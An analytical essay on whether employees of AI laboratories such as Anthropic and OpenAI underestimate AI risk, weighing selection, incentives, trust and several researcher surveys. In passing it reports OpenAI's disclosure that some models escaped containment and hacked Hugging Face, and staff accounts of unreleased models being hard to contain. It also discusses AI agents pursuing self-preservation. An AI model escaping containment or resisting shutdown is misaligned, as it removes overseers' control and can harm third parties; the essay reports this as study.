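Two arguments support the prediction that employees of AI laboratories will give lower estimates of risk than outsiders. One relies on the surveys and the experiments on roles, and the other on trust, so the prediction could be right even if one argument fails. The argument about trust has a gap, because it works only if employees trust a laboratory's managers more than outsiders do. The prediction will be wrong if something else about AI laboratories raises their employees' estimates by more than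 the job lowers them.

### Laboratories that recruited worried people

The surveys moderately support the claim that people in an industry see less risk in it than outsiders do. Industry toxicologists doubted animal cancer tests more than academics did, and nuclear plant staff thought a serious accident less likely than the public did. But much of this difference could come from who chooses to work in an industry, since people who are afraid of reactors rarely apply for jobs at nuclear plants. At some AI laboratories, by contrast, people who were worried about AI's risks seem to have been more likely to join.

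Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is the clearest example. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says that the founders thought AI might matter as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions but weren't confident it would go well. Engineers who fear AI have a particular reason to choose a company founded on that fear, while those who think it is harmless can join any technology company. If the more worried half of the engineers in the earlier selection model had joined the industry, the insiders would have averaged 27% and the outsiders 3%.

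Hiring may reinforce this. Anthropic asks job candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires*, which relays reports by Fortune and Axios. The question may put off applicants who mainly want money, though a well-prepared one can guess the answer the interviewer wants.

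Even if AI laboratories attract people who are more worried about risk than their peers, working there could still make them less worried. Suppose recruits arrive with an average risk estimate of 20%, a few years at the laboratory lower it to 13%, and comparable outsiders average 10%. A survey would then contradict the prediction that staff see less risk than outsiders, even though the job had lowered the staff's estimates.

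Reversed selection may also be fading. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* reports that Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024. By late September 2026 it had 5,300, so at least 82% of them had been there for less than two years. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, contrasts employees who hope to profit from the company's stock market listing with effective altruists, members of a movement in which worry about AI is common. If the 940 earlier employees had all stayed and their risk estimates averaged 25%, while the newcomers' averaged 10%, the company's average would have fallen from 25% to about 13% without anyone changing their mind.

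### Unpublished results and the missing accident record

Laboratory staff also know things that outsiders don't. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), more than two dozen sources describe unreleased models at the two companies as far more powerful than the public ones and hard to contain in internal tests. Inside knowledge may well reassure a nuclear engineer if it mostly concerns safeguards that work, but it should raise an AI researcher's estimate of the risk if it mostly concerns safeguards that fail.

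TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* quotes Jeremie Harris, who interviewed laboratory staff for a report to the US State Department. In his experience, the people who track the risks most closely are often the most concerned. But he heard from people who wanted to share their worries, so this may not be true of laboratory staff in general.

If inside information explains a difference between employees' and outsiders' views of risk, the gap should shrink when a laboratory publishes its internal results, because outsiders can then take them into account too. If the gap persists among people who have all read the same results, some other explanation is more likely.

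Even staff with full access lack the kind of evidence that experts on older hazards have. Engineers can count reactor failures and toxicologists can count tumours, but there have been no AI catastrophes to count. Harris and his co-authors argue that this absence is not evidence that larger systems will be safe. Their claim would be slightly too strong if the risk stayed constant. Suppose one researcher thinks each new generation of models carries a 1% chance of catastrophe and another thinks 10%. Five generations without a catastrophe would favour the lower figure by a ratio of about 1.6, raising an undecided colleague's confidence in it from 50% to 62%. But each generation is more capable than the last, and if risk grows with capability, the absence of a catastrophe is even less reassuring.

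The Irish Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports OpenAI's disclosure that some of its models had escaped containment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. There is no accepted way to turn such an incident into a probability of human extinction, so estimates depend heavily on judgement, which gives an employer more room to influence them. Equally informed people are also likely to start with very different estimates. If laboratories end up with mostly the more worried or mostly the less worried, that selection alone could produce a large gap between employees and outsiders.

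### Whether the job would lower an estimate

The experiments show that a role can change a judgement, but the participants knew which answer their side wanted. The answer an AI laboratory wants is less obvious. Anthropic warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Companies routinely disclose many risks before going public, but this warning matches what Anthropic's founders had said for years. An employee of such a company whose beliefs move toward her colleagues' could easily become more worried about AI.

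Some critics think commercial interest also encourages high estimates of risk. Ghaffary notes in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* that people have often dismissed AI leaders' dire predictions as marketing, or as attempts to win regulation that benefits the leading companies. That might explain what executives say in public, but it explains less well what engineers would write in an anonymous survey. An employee who owns shares in her company gains most if AI seems powerful and the company seems able to control it, so she has a motive to see less risk in her employer, but not necessarily in AI as a whole.

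IBTimes UK reports that Anthropic's outstanding stock options were worth about $98 billion on 30 June 2026, after subtracting the cost of exercising them. Joe Carlsmith, who had spent years writing about AI risk, discussed the financial conflict of interest when he took a job at the company. In the comments on Carlsmith (2025), *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, an employee who owns shares argued that their value accounts for only a tiny fraction of the bias in that employee's thinking, and was more concerned about other pressures, such as social surroundings and having a stable, high-status job. Another commenter replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them.

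The experiments support the reply, since the agents who valued a company greatly underestimated how much their roles had influenced them. But the employee may still be right that money matters less than other pressures, since agents on a fixed fee were also biased. A job at an AI laboratory plausibly lowers people's estimates of the risk from that laboratory, but there is much less reason to expect it to lower their estimates of the risk from AI in general.

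### Whether staff trust their managers

Even if trust lowers perceived risk, which surveys haven't established, the effect is probably modest. Suppose staff trust a laboratory's managers one standard deviation more than outsiders do. At the correlation of 0.3 that Sjöberg considers typical, staff would rate the risk 0.3 standard deviations lower. With the spread of opinion in the earlier selection model, if outsiders put the risk at 10%, staff would put it at about 7%.

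Staff may not trust their managers much. Several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. According to *Call on AI Companies*, which urges laboratories to publish their whistleblowing policies, interviews with current and former insiders show that many don't know, understand or trust their company's internal reporting system.

Journalists and campaigners probably hear more from dissatisfied employees than from contented ones, and neither compares staff with outsiders. A researcher might distrust the reporting system but think highly of the people who run the safety tests. AIWI, a non-profit that works on protections for AI employees, has invited staff at six companies to take an anonymous survey about barriers to speaking up and how their employers evaluate concerns. Its results could show how common distrust is, but the survey is only for employees,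 so it can't compare them with outsiders.

*Risk perception among nuclear power plant personnel* found that workers who thought an accident more likely were less committed to their organisation. This relationship could be weaker or even reversed at a laboratory founded on worry about AI, because employees who worry about the danger may see it as the reason their work matters.

Trust in one's own managers also matters only for the risks they control. An engineer can completely trust her own company and still expect a careless rival to cause a disaster.

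### Risk from AI, from one's own laboratory and from rivals

A survey only about the risk from AI would therefore miss much of what the older research predicts. The table lists the predictions separately.

| Question | Prediction | Main complication |
|---|---|---|
| Risk from AI in general | Staff see slightly less than comparable outsiders | Reversed selection and alarming internal results could make staff see more |
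| Risk from one's own laboratory | Staff see less than outsiders do | People may join the laboratory that already seemed safest to them |
| Risk from rival laboratories | Staff see about as much as outsiders do, or more | Staff who have worked for a rival may trust it |
| Support for strict rules | No clear difference | Rules could hurt an employer or restrain its competitors |
| New and long-serving staff | Long-serving staff see less risk | Early recruits may have been unusually worried, and usually own more valuable shares |

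An employee of an AI laboratory can consider the overall risk of a catastrophe high and the risk from her own laboratory low. Suppose five laboratories could each cause a catastrophe, independently of the others. If she gives her own laboratory a 2% chance of causing one and each of its four rivals a 6% chance, her estimates imply that the chance of at least one laboratory causing a catastrophe is 1 − 0.98 × 0.94⁴, or about 23%.

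If staff at all five laboratories put the risk from their own laboratory at 2% and the risk from each rival at 6%, some of them must be wrong. The overall risk is about 10% if they are right about their own laboratories and about 27% if they are right about their rivals. Researchers could therefore detect a bias in favour of employers without knowing the true risk. This comparison also largely removes the influence of temperament, since someone who worries about everything will worry about both her own laboratory and its rivals. It could not show that employers caused the bias, because people may choose to work at laboratories they already consider safer.

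Carlsmith's case shows that someone can prefer their own employer without thinking it is safe. He moved to Anthropic from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He estimated a double-digit percentage chance that technology like Anthropic's destroys humanity's future, and wrote that the company had "a serious chance" of causing or helping to cause human extinction or disempowerment. He took the job anyway, partly because he thought things would be worse if Anthropic didn't exist.

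These views are consistent. In the example of the five laboratories, suppose the employee's laboratory develops safety methods that its rivals copy, and that without it each rival's risk would be 7% instead of 6%. The overall risk without the laboratory would be 25% instead of 23%, so a laboratory that might itself cause a catastrophe would still make one less likely. This is also a convenient belief for an employee, and outsiders will find it hard to check.

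Surveys need to ask about support for rules separately from perceived risk. In the case of radiation, many laboratory scientists believed in a threshold but still recommended stricter standards. Business Today's *AI creators ask for slowdown* describes a petition in which more than 1,100 employees of AI companies ask the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could sign it as readily as someone who puts it at 50%, since even 1% is a terrible risk. An employee might also sign because she wants to slow down but fears that her company would fall behind if it did so alone.

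### Whether to discount an insider's estimate

If AI laboratory staff did give lower estimates than comparable outsiders, should readers adjust for it? That depends on what caused the difference.

If staff see less risk because they have better information, raising their estimates to match outsiders' would discard that information. Outsiders should instead move toward the staff's estimates, at least if they have good reason to believe that the information is real and representative.

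Motivated reasoning does call for a correction. Suppose an employee reports a risk of 5%, and we somehow know that her job has lowered her estimate by 0.5 in log-odds. To undo this:

- Convert 5% to log-odds: ln(0.05/0.95) = −2.94.
- Add back the shift: −2.94 + 0.5 = −2.44.
- Convert the result to a probability: 1/(1 + e^2.44), or about 8%.

Applying the correction in log-odds multiplies the odds by the same factor for every estimate, which raises 1% to 1.6% and 50% to 62%. Adding three percentage points instead would quadruple an estimate of 1% but hardly change one of 50%.

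The shift of 0.5 is invented. Nobody has measured how far working at an AI laboratory changes a person's risk estimate, or shown that it lowers the estimate at all. The right figure would still be 5% if the true shift were zero, and would be 12.5% if it were 1.0. A reader might also repeat a correction that the employee has already made. An employee who knows about this research may have started at 5% and reported 8% to allow for her own bias, and a reader who then adds another 0.5 will arrive at 12.5%.

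Selection makes the average estimate at a laboratory a poor guide to what qualified people think. Researchers could correct for this by also surveying qualified people who work elsewhere, including some who turned down job offers from the laboratory. But selection doesn't show that anyone's reasons are wrong. If an engineer studied the question, concluded that the risk was 2% and then took the job, the job can't have caused her conclusion. Her figure alone is weak evidence if the laboratory mostly attracts people with low estimates, but anyone can examine the argument behind it.

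At a laboratory that attracted worried people, the two corrections could go in opposite directions. The staff's average estimate of risk might be too high because of who joined, even if working there has lowered each person's estimate.

If socialisation led a hundred employees to take their views from the same ten colleagues, their agreement should count as closer to ten independent opinions than a hundred. That is a reason to be less confident in their average estimate, but not to raise or lower it unless the ten colleagues were biased in a known direction. Carlsmith acknowledged that Anthropic could be an echo chamber and planned to stay in touch with people who held other views. He had also published many of his core views on AI before he joined, so readers will find it easier to tell whether they change.

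The same reasoning applies to outsiders. An employee of an AI safety organisation may have joined because she feared AI, may have colleagues who share that fear, and may find it harder to raise money if the danger seems small. In the discussion of Carlsmith's post, one commenter thought friends and colleagues might distort a person's judgement more than shares do, and added that this applied to AI pessimists too. Outsiders can also have a financial interest in the industry. Before he started at Anthropic, Carlsmith owned shares in other companies whose value was tied to AI.

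Correcting only one side's estimates could therefore mislead. Suppose an insider reports 5% and an outsider reports 10%, and that the insider's job has lowered their estimate by 0.5 in log-odds while the outsider's has raised theirs by the same amount. The corrected figures are 8% for the insider and 6% for the outsider, so the insider is more worried. Insiders with valuable shares usually have more money at stake, which is some reason to expect a larger bias among them, but the experiments don't show that bias grows with the sum involved.

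Researchers could use Anthropic's stock market listing to measure how a financial stake affects risk perception. IBTimes UK reports that some eligible shareholders could transfer up to 10% of their holdings from the first day of trading, and another 35% after the company released its annual results for 2026. Because the terms differ between shareholders, researchers could ask employees for risk estimates before and after each date and compare those newly allowed to sell with those who still have to wait. Comparing people who sold with people who didn't would be less informative, since some may sell because they have become more worried.

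## What surveys and staff statements show about AI risk estimates

The predictions about AI laboratories concern staff at a handful of companies, but the largest surveys of AI researchers sort people into broad sectors such as "university" and "private company". These surveys can show whether researchers in industry tend to see less risk, but little about OpenAI or Anthropic in particular. Laboratory staff have also signed petitions and resigned in public, which is harder to interpret because these people chose to speak up.

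### University and company researchers in the United States

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest comparison by employer. It reports a Pew Research Center survey of 1,013 AI experts in the United States, conducted between August and October 2024. The experts had written papers for or presented at least at one of 21 AI conferences. About 66% (roughly 670 people) worked at a college or university, and 21% (roughly 210) worked at a private company.

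| Answer | University | Company |
|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on the US over 20 years will be negative | 17% | 10% |
| AI's impact on the US over 20 years will be positive | 55% | 63% |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 15% | 12% |
| AI is more likely to harm them personally than benefit them | 16% | 11% |
| Little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 39% |
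| Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively | 56% | 48% |

Company experts were more optimistic throughout, as the older research would predict, but mostly by a small margin. If these were random samples, the margin of error for the gap in positive answers would be about 7.5 points, so the actual gap of 8 points would be barely statistically significant. The difference in concern could easily be due to chance. The gap in expected impact is about 0.2 or 0.3 standard deviations, depending on whether one counts the positive or the negative answers. That is at the low end of the range of gaps between industry and academic toxicologists.

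Sex made a much larger difference than employer. Among the experts, 63% of men but only 36% of women expected a positive impact. If the share of women were 10 percentage points higher in the university group than in the company group, that alone would account for about 3 points of the 8-point gap. The published comparison doesn't adjust for sex, age or field.

The 21-point gap in confidence in companies, about half a standard deviation, is far too large to be due to chance. It supports one step in the argument about trust, that people in the industry trust those who manage the hazard more than outsiders do. At the correlation of 0.3 that Sjöberg considers typical for trust and perceived risk, this difference in trust would correspond to about 0.16 standard deviations less perceived risk, or between half and three-quarters of the gap in expected impact. This calculation doesn't show that trust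 lowers perceived risk, because people who expect AI to go well may trust AI companies for that reason.

The question was about US companies in general, so a company expert could have been thinking of her own employer, its rivals or both. Some company experts were clearly critical of the industry. One told Pew Research Center interviewers that companies have "a ton of responsibility" but doubted that this has much influence on what they decide to pursue and how fast they release it.

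People who expect AI to have a positive impact may also see high risks. For example, a company researcher could expect AI to cure diseases, give it a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and truthfully tell Pew that its impact will probably be positive. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues cite research by Bao and colleagues in which about 41% of 2,352 AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public.

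Finally, only 12% of the people Pew selected completed the survey. The first invitations produced very few replies, so Pew added a $25 gift card and rewrote the invitation to stress the topic. That may have attracted people with strong opinions about AI, though it's not obvious why the effect would have been stronger at universities than at companies.

### What researchers say worries them most

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, surveyed a larger and more international group. In June and July 2024 they emailed almost 100,000 researchers who had recently written AI preprints, and analysed 4,260 replies. Of the respondents, 77% worked at universities or research organisations, and the rest in industry or the public sector.

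Only 3.4% of the 3,718 answers to the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" mentioned existential risk. Malicious use (10.6%), other misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%) all came up more often.

The 3% figure is the share of researchers who named extinction when asked for a single worry, so it doesn't show how many take the risk seriously or how likely they think it is. Someone who thinks AI has a 5% chance of causing human extinction and will certainly flood elections with fake videos might well answer "misinformation".

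The figure also depends on how the researchers sorted the answers. They had separate categories for alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Some answers received more than one label, but if the five categories didn't overlap, they would cover 12% of answers, slightly more than malicious use. Most of these answers don't mention extinction, and "AI will be misaligned" could mean many things. Still, a different set of labels could have put worries about advanced AI near the top of the list. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, notes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that more people worried about controlling future AI than about extinction as such.

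She said the 3% share was "consistent" between academia and industry. This is mild evidence against the idea that company researchers push existential risk out of their minds. With groups of this size, the survey would probably have missed a gap of less than about 1.4 percentage points. If 3.7% of university researchers and 2.3% of the others had named existential risk, the overall figure would still have been 3.4%, and the difference could have been due to chance.

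On other questions, O'Donovan and colleagues did find differences by sector, and they don't all point the same way:

- Researchers at companies were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks.
- They were also more likely to name hype as their main worry (7%, compared with 4%), and less likely to name environmental damage (0% and 2%).
- They named job losses slightly more often (9% and 7%), although their employers sell the products that might replace workers.
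- Almost as many of them (43%, compared with 47% of academics) wanted AI companies to train models only on work whose creators had given explicit permission.

The first of these results is the best evidence in the survey for the predicted difference. The result about permission is perhaps the best evidence against it, since requiring permission would be expensive for many AI companies. The result about jobs is borderline. Even if all the respondents outside universities had worked at companies, there would have been only about 855 of them, and a two-point gap would have a p-value of around 0.05.

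Researchers' concern about AI risk seems to have depended more on what they expected from the technology than on who employed them. About half agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work, is inevitable. Of those who did, 5% worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who didn't. A company that hires mainly people who expect AGI would therefore probably have a larger share of worried staff than a typical computer science department, even if working there didn't change their views.

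### Whether sceptics have missed the arguments

Employees of AI laboratories are presumably more likely than other researchers to have met the arguments for catastrophic risk. If hearing those arguments makes people worry, staff might see more risk than outsiders even though they work in the industry. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts both what they believed and how well they knew the literature. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.)

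Sixty-three percent of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard the term. It refers to the tendency of intelligent agents with very different goals to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Respondents who knew the term better were less likely to think catastrophic risks are overstated (a correlation of −0.23). Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

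Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research more than from disagreement with it. That could be true, but people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. A few safety researchers could also account for much of the negative correlation between familiarity and scepticism. The published percentages imply that there were about eight, and they were far less inclined than the other experts to think catastrophic risks are overstated. If they were also 1.5 standard deviations more familiar with instrumental convergence (a hypothetical figure), they alone would produce a correlation of about −0.19, even if familiarity and scepticism were unrelated among the other experts.

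In an experiment within the survey, Field randomly assigned participants to read one of four short texts. Three warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. Opinions hardly changed, and the effects of the texts didn't clearly differ. This is some evidence that the arguments themselves don't have a large effect, but only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per text, and reading an excerpt for a few minutes is a poor substitute for years of discussion with colleagues.

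Field also reports average agreement by profession, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
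| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Industry experts were a little more dismissive of catastrophic risk than academics, but also a little less confident that AI could be switched off and less likely to consider safety work a waste of time. These differences are weak evidence, because the percentages imply that only about 14 respondents worked in industry. For the first statement, the margin of error on the gap between industry and academia is about 0.7 points, more than twice the gap.

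The gap between safety researchers and everyone else is much larger, and it raises the same problem as the Union of Concerned Scientists. Most of the safety researchers came from one AI safety fellowship, which also funded the study. People apply for such a fellowship because they think the risk is serious. Comparing "industry" with "safety researchers" would therefore show a very large difference that has little to do with being paid by a company.

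### The audience at a Harvard book talk

In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a poll of the audience. Of roughly 180 attendees, 89 answered both before and after the talk. The 25 respondents affiliated with academia and the 64 others did not differ significantly in how likely they thought it was that AI would cause extinction or permanently disempower humanity, or in anything else the poll measured.

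The poll compared a university community with its neighbours and did not ask respondents whether they worked in AI, so it provides almost no evidence about employers. The academic group consisted of 8 faculty members or researchers, 9 graduate students or similar, 4 undergraduates and 4 university staff. The other group included 13 retired people and 22 who worked outside science.

The groups were also too small to detect moderate differences reliably. If individual estimates had a standard deviation of 28 percentage points, which is plausible when answers range from under 5% to over 95%, the poll had an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of about 18 points and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. If one group had averaged 45% and the other 55%, the researchers would probably have reported no significant difference.

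A larger audience would not have corrected for who chose to attend. Before Soares spoke, the typical respondent already put the risk at around 50%, and 93% agreed that reducing it should be a global priority. In a 2023 poll, 70% of US voters agreed with the same statement, as did about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. If only people who are already worried attend such a talk, academics and non-academics in the hall will look similarly worried, even if worry is four times as common in one group as in the other outside it.

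The poll complicates Field's result about familiarity. Before the event, people who had heard a lot about the arguments didn't see significantly more risk than people who had heard little. Afterwards, nine of the 15 people with little previous exposure raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. An hour with a persuasive author may change newcomers' minds more than an excerpt does. But there was no comparison group, the newcomers may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, and the speaker was one of the two people who wrote up the results.

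### How little "industry" says about the laboratories

In these surveys, an engineer who adapts a model to detect fraud at a bank counts as industry, as does someone who trains OpenAI's most capable models. The bank's engineer has no obvious stake in whether people think AI could cause human extinction, and probably no inside knowledge of that risk.

A few laboratory employees could also differ sharply from other company experts without affecting the average much. Suppose 10% of Pew's company experts, or about 21 people, worked at leading AI laboratories. If 40% of those 21 expected AI to have a negative impact, and 7% of the other company experts did, the total would be the 10% that Pew found. The laboratory staff would then be more than twice as likely as the university experts to expect a negative impact, even though company experts as a whole looked more optimistic. The total could also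 be 10% if none of the 21 expected a negative impact. Even if Pew had published the laboratory staff's answers separately, the margin of error for such a small group could be as large as 21 points.

The surveys are also getting old. Pew and O'Donovan and colleagues both collected their answers in 2024, when Anthropic had fewer than a fifth of its present staff. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) predates ChatGPT. It surveyed 524 people who had published at the leading AI conferences and compared their answers with those from a 2016 survey. Its results are useful as history, but Field notes that ChatGPT's release changed researchers' expectations considerably, and suggests that results from even a few years earlier may no longer hold.

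A survey that put identical questions to laboratory staff, other company researchers and university researchers would be a far better test. It would need about 370 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap like the one Pew found in negative expectations (17% versus 10%). Representative replies would be hard to get from employees who may worry about who will see them. AIWI's survey has the right respondents but no outsiders to compare them with.

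### Whether surveys by worried organisations exaggerate the risk

Critics say some of the best-known surveys of AI researchers have the opposite bias to the one suspected in industry, because they reflect the concerns of the groups that run them.

The 2023 *Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, by Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, covered 2,778 researchers. It included a question about the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to Kestin and Soares, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, so a minority with high estimates must have pulled up the mean.

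O'Donovan and colleagues object that the organisation behind the survey has "a focus on existential risk", and that the question treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future. In their view, asking for a probability hides researchers' uncertainty and leaves no room for other ways to think about risk. They have a point, because many respondents may never have considered the question, and a person with no opinion will still give a number when asked for one. Five per cent is a natural choice for someone who means "unlikely, but I can't rule it out".

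Grace has defended the survey's methods in a published Q&A. The survey asked about extinction in several ways, which makes it less likely that one loaded phrase produced the result. Kestin and Soares, who consider the danger serious, add that bias could also lower the estimates, since people who choose a career in AI may be inclined to underestimate its dangers.

According to Field, roughly 40% of respondents gave catastrophic outcomes more than a 10% chance, but self-selection could have skewed that figure. If these worried researchers were half as likely as others to take part, the true share would be about 57%. Even if they were twice as likely, about a quarter of the field would still hold estimates that most people would find alarming.

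The critics have preferences too. O'Donovan and colleagues call existential risks "speculative" and present their 3% figure as a corrective to the attention these risks receive. Each team chose a question likely to produce the kind of result it thought important, and each result is probably a fair answer to its question. The same researcher could give extinction a 5% chance in one survey and name misinformation as her main worry in the other.

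The charge also matters less for comparisons between employers than for the overall level of concern. As with Sandia's funding of the nuclear waste surveys, a slanted question would distort the gap only if one group reacted to it more strongly than the other. That could happen if, for example, company researchers distrusted a survey from an organization they saw as hostile to their work.

### Letters and resignations

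In July 2026, employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition on pacing automated AI development that more than 1,100 had signed by its launch. It is the largest public statement by AI company staff discussed here, and it suggests that working in the industry does not make everyone complacent.

The letter doesn't show what typical employees believe, because people chose whether to sign it. If 20,000 people could have signed, the 1,100 who did are 5.5% of them. The rest may have disagreed, never seen the letter, objected to one sentence or preferred not to sign anything. A signature also doesn't show how large the signer thinks the risk is.

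Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the letter. Signing a petition that an employer opposes takes some courage, so a signature is good evidence of strong feeling. When the employer approves, people who are only mildly concerned may sign as well, perhaps because their manager has, which would make each signature weaker evidence. Suppose half of a company's employees are seriously worried. Without the employer's approval, 30% of them and 3% of the others sign, so 91% of signatories are seriously worried. With approval, the shares rise to 40% and 20%, and the petition gets nearly twice as many signatures, but only 67% of signatories are seriously worried.

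Employees who signed the letter before they knew their company would support it took more of a risk than those who signed afterwards. The companies' endorsement suggests that the letter's request was compatible with what they wanted, at least in public. A rule that slows every laboratory equally puts each at much less of a disadvantage than slowing down alone would.

Resigning with a public warning is stronger evidence of sincere concern than signing a statement, because someone who gives up a well-paid job over safety probably means what she says. She may still be wrong about the risk. People who resign this way are also even less representative than the signatories, because reporters write about researchers who leave with a warning but rarely about those who leave for a start-up or who grow less worried and stay.

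The number of resignations is also a poor guide to opinion within a company. If 1% of the staff at a laboratory with 5,000 employees were alarmed, that would be 50 people. If they resigned one at a time, each with a public warning, there would be a warning almost every week for a year. The same number of resignations could come from a company where 20% of the staff were alarmed but most of them stayed, either because they needed the salary or because, like Carlsmith, they thought they could do more good inside.

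### Companies' own risk ratings

AI laboratories also publish assessments of the risks from their own models, often in system cards, the reports that accompany a new model and describe how the company tested it. In Anthropic's 2026 system cards, the company's risk rating rose from "very low" to "low", but this does not necessarily mean that its staff became more worried.

A system card may reveal less than a survey about what an AI company's staff believe. A small number of people write it, managers approve it, and it has to serve customers, regulators and critics as well as colleagues. NASA's official figure for the risk of losing a shuttle, for example, was a very poor guide to what its engineers believed. A system card also rates the danger from a particular model, which could be low even if its writers think that AI as a whole is likely to end badly.

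The change in wording from "very low" to "low" is also hard to interpret. "Low" might mean 1 in 100 to one reader and 1 in 10,000 to another, and a company may not use the word the same way from one model to the next. The rating could have risen because the models became more dangerous, because the tests improved or because the company became more cautious in its claims. A company that wanted only to reassure people would presumably have left the rating at "very low", so the change is modest evidence against that motive, though the new rating may still be too low.

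Comparing a company's risk rating with an outside assessment can help if both cover the same model, kind of harm and safeguards. An outside tester who examines a model without its safeguards may find it far more dangerous than the company does, even if the two don't disagree about anything. Their ratings may also differ because the company has seen every internal test and the outsider usually hasn't. If outsiders with equal access repeatedly gave higher ratings than the companies did, and later incidents tended to support the higher ratings, that would be good evidence that companies underrate the risks of their own models, though it would not show whether employees believed the published ratings.
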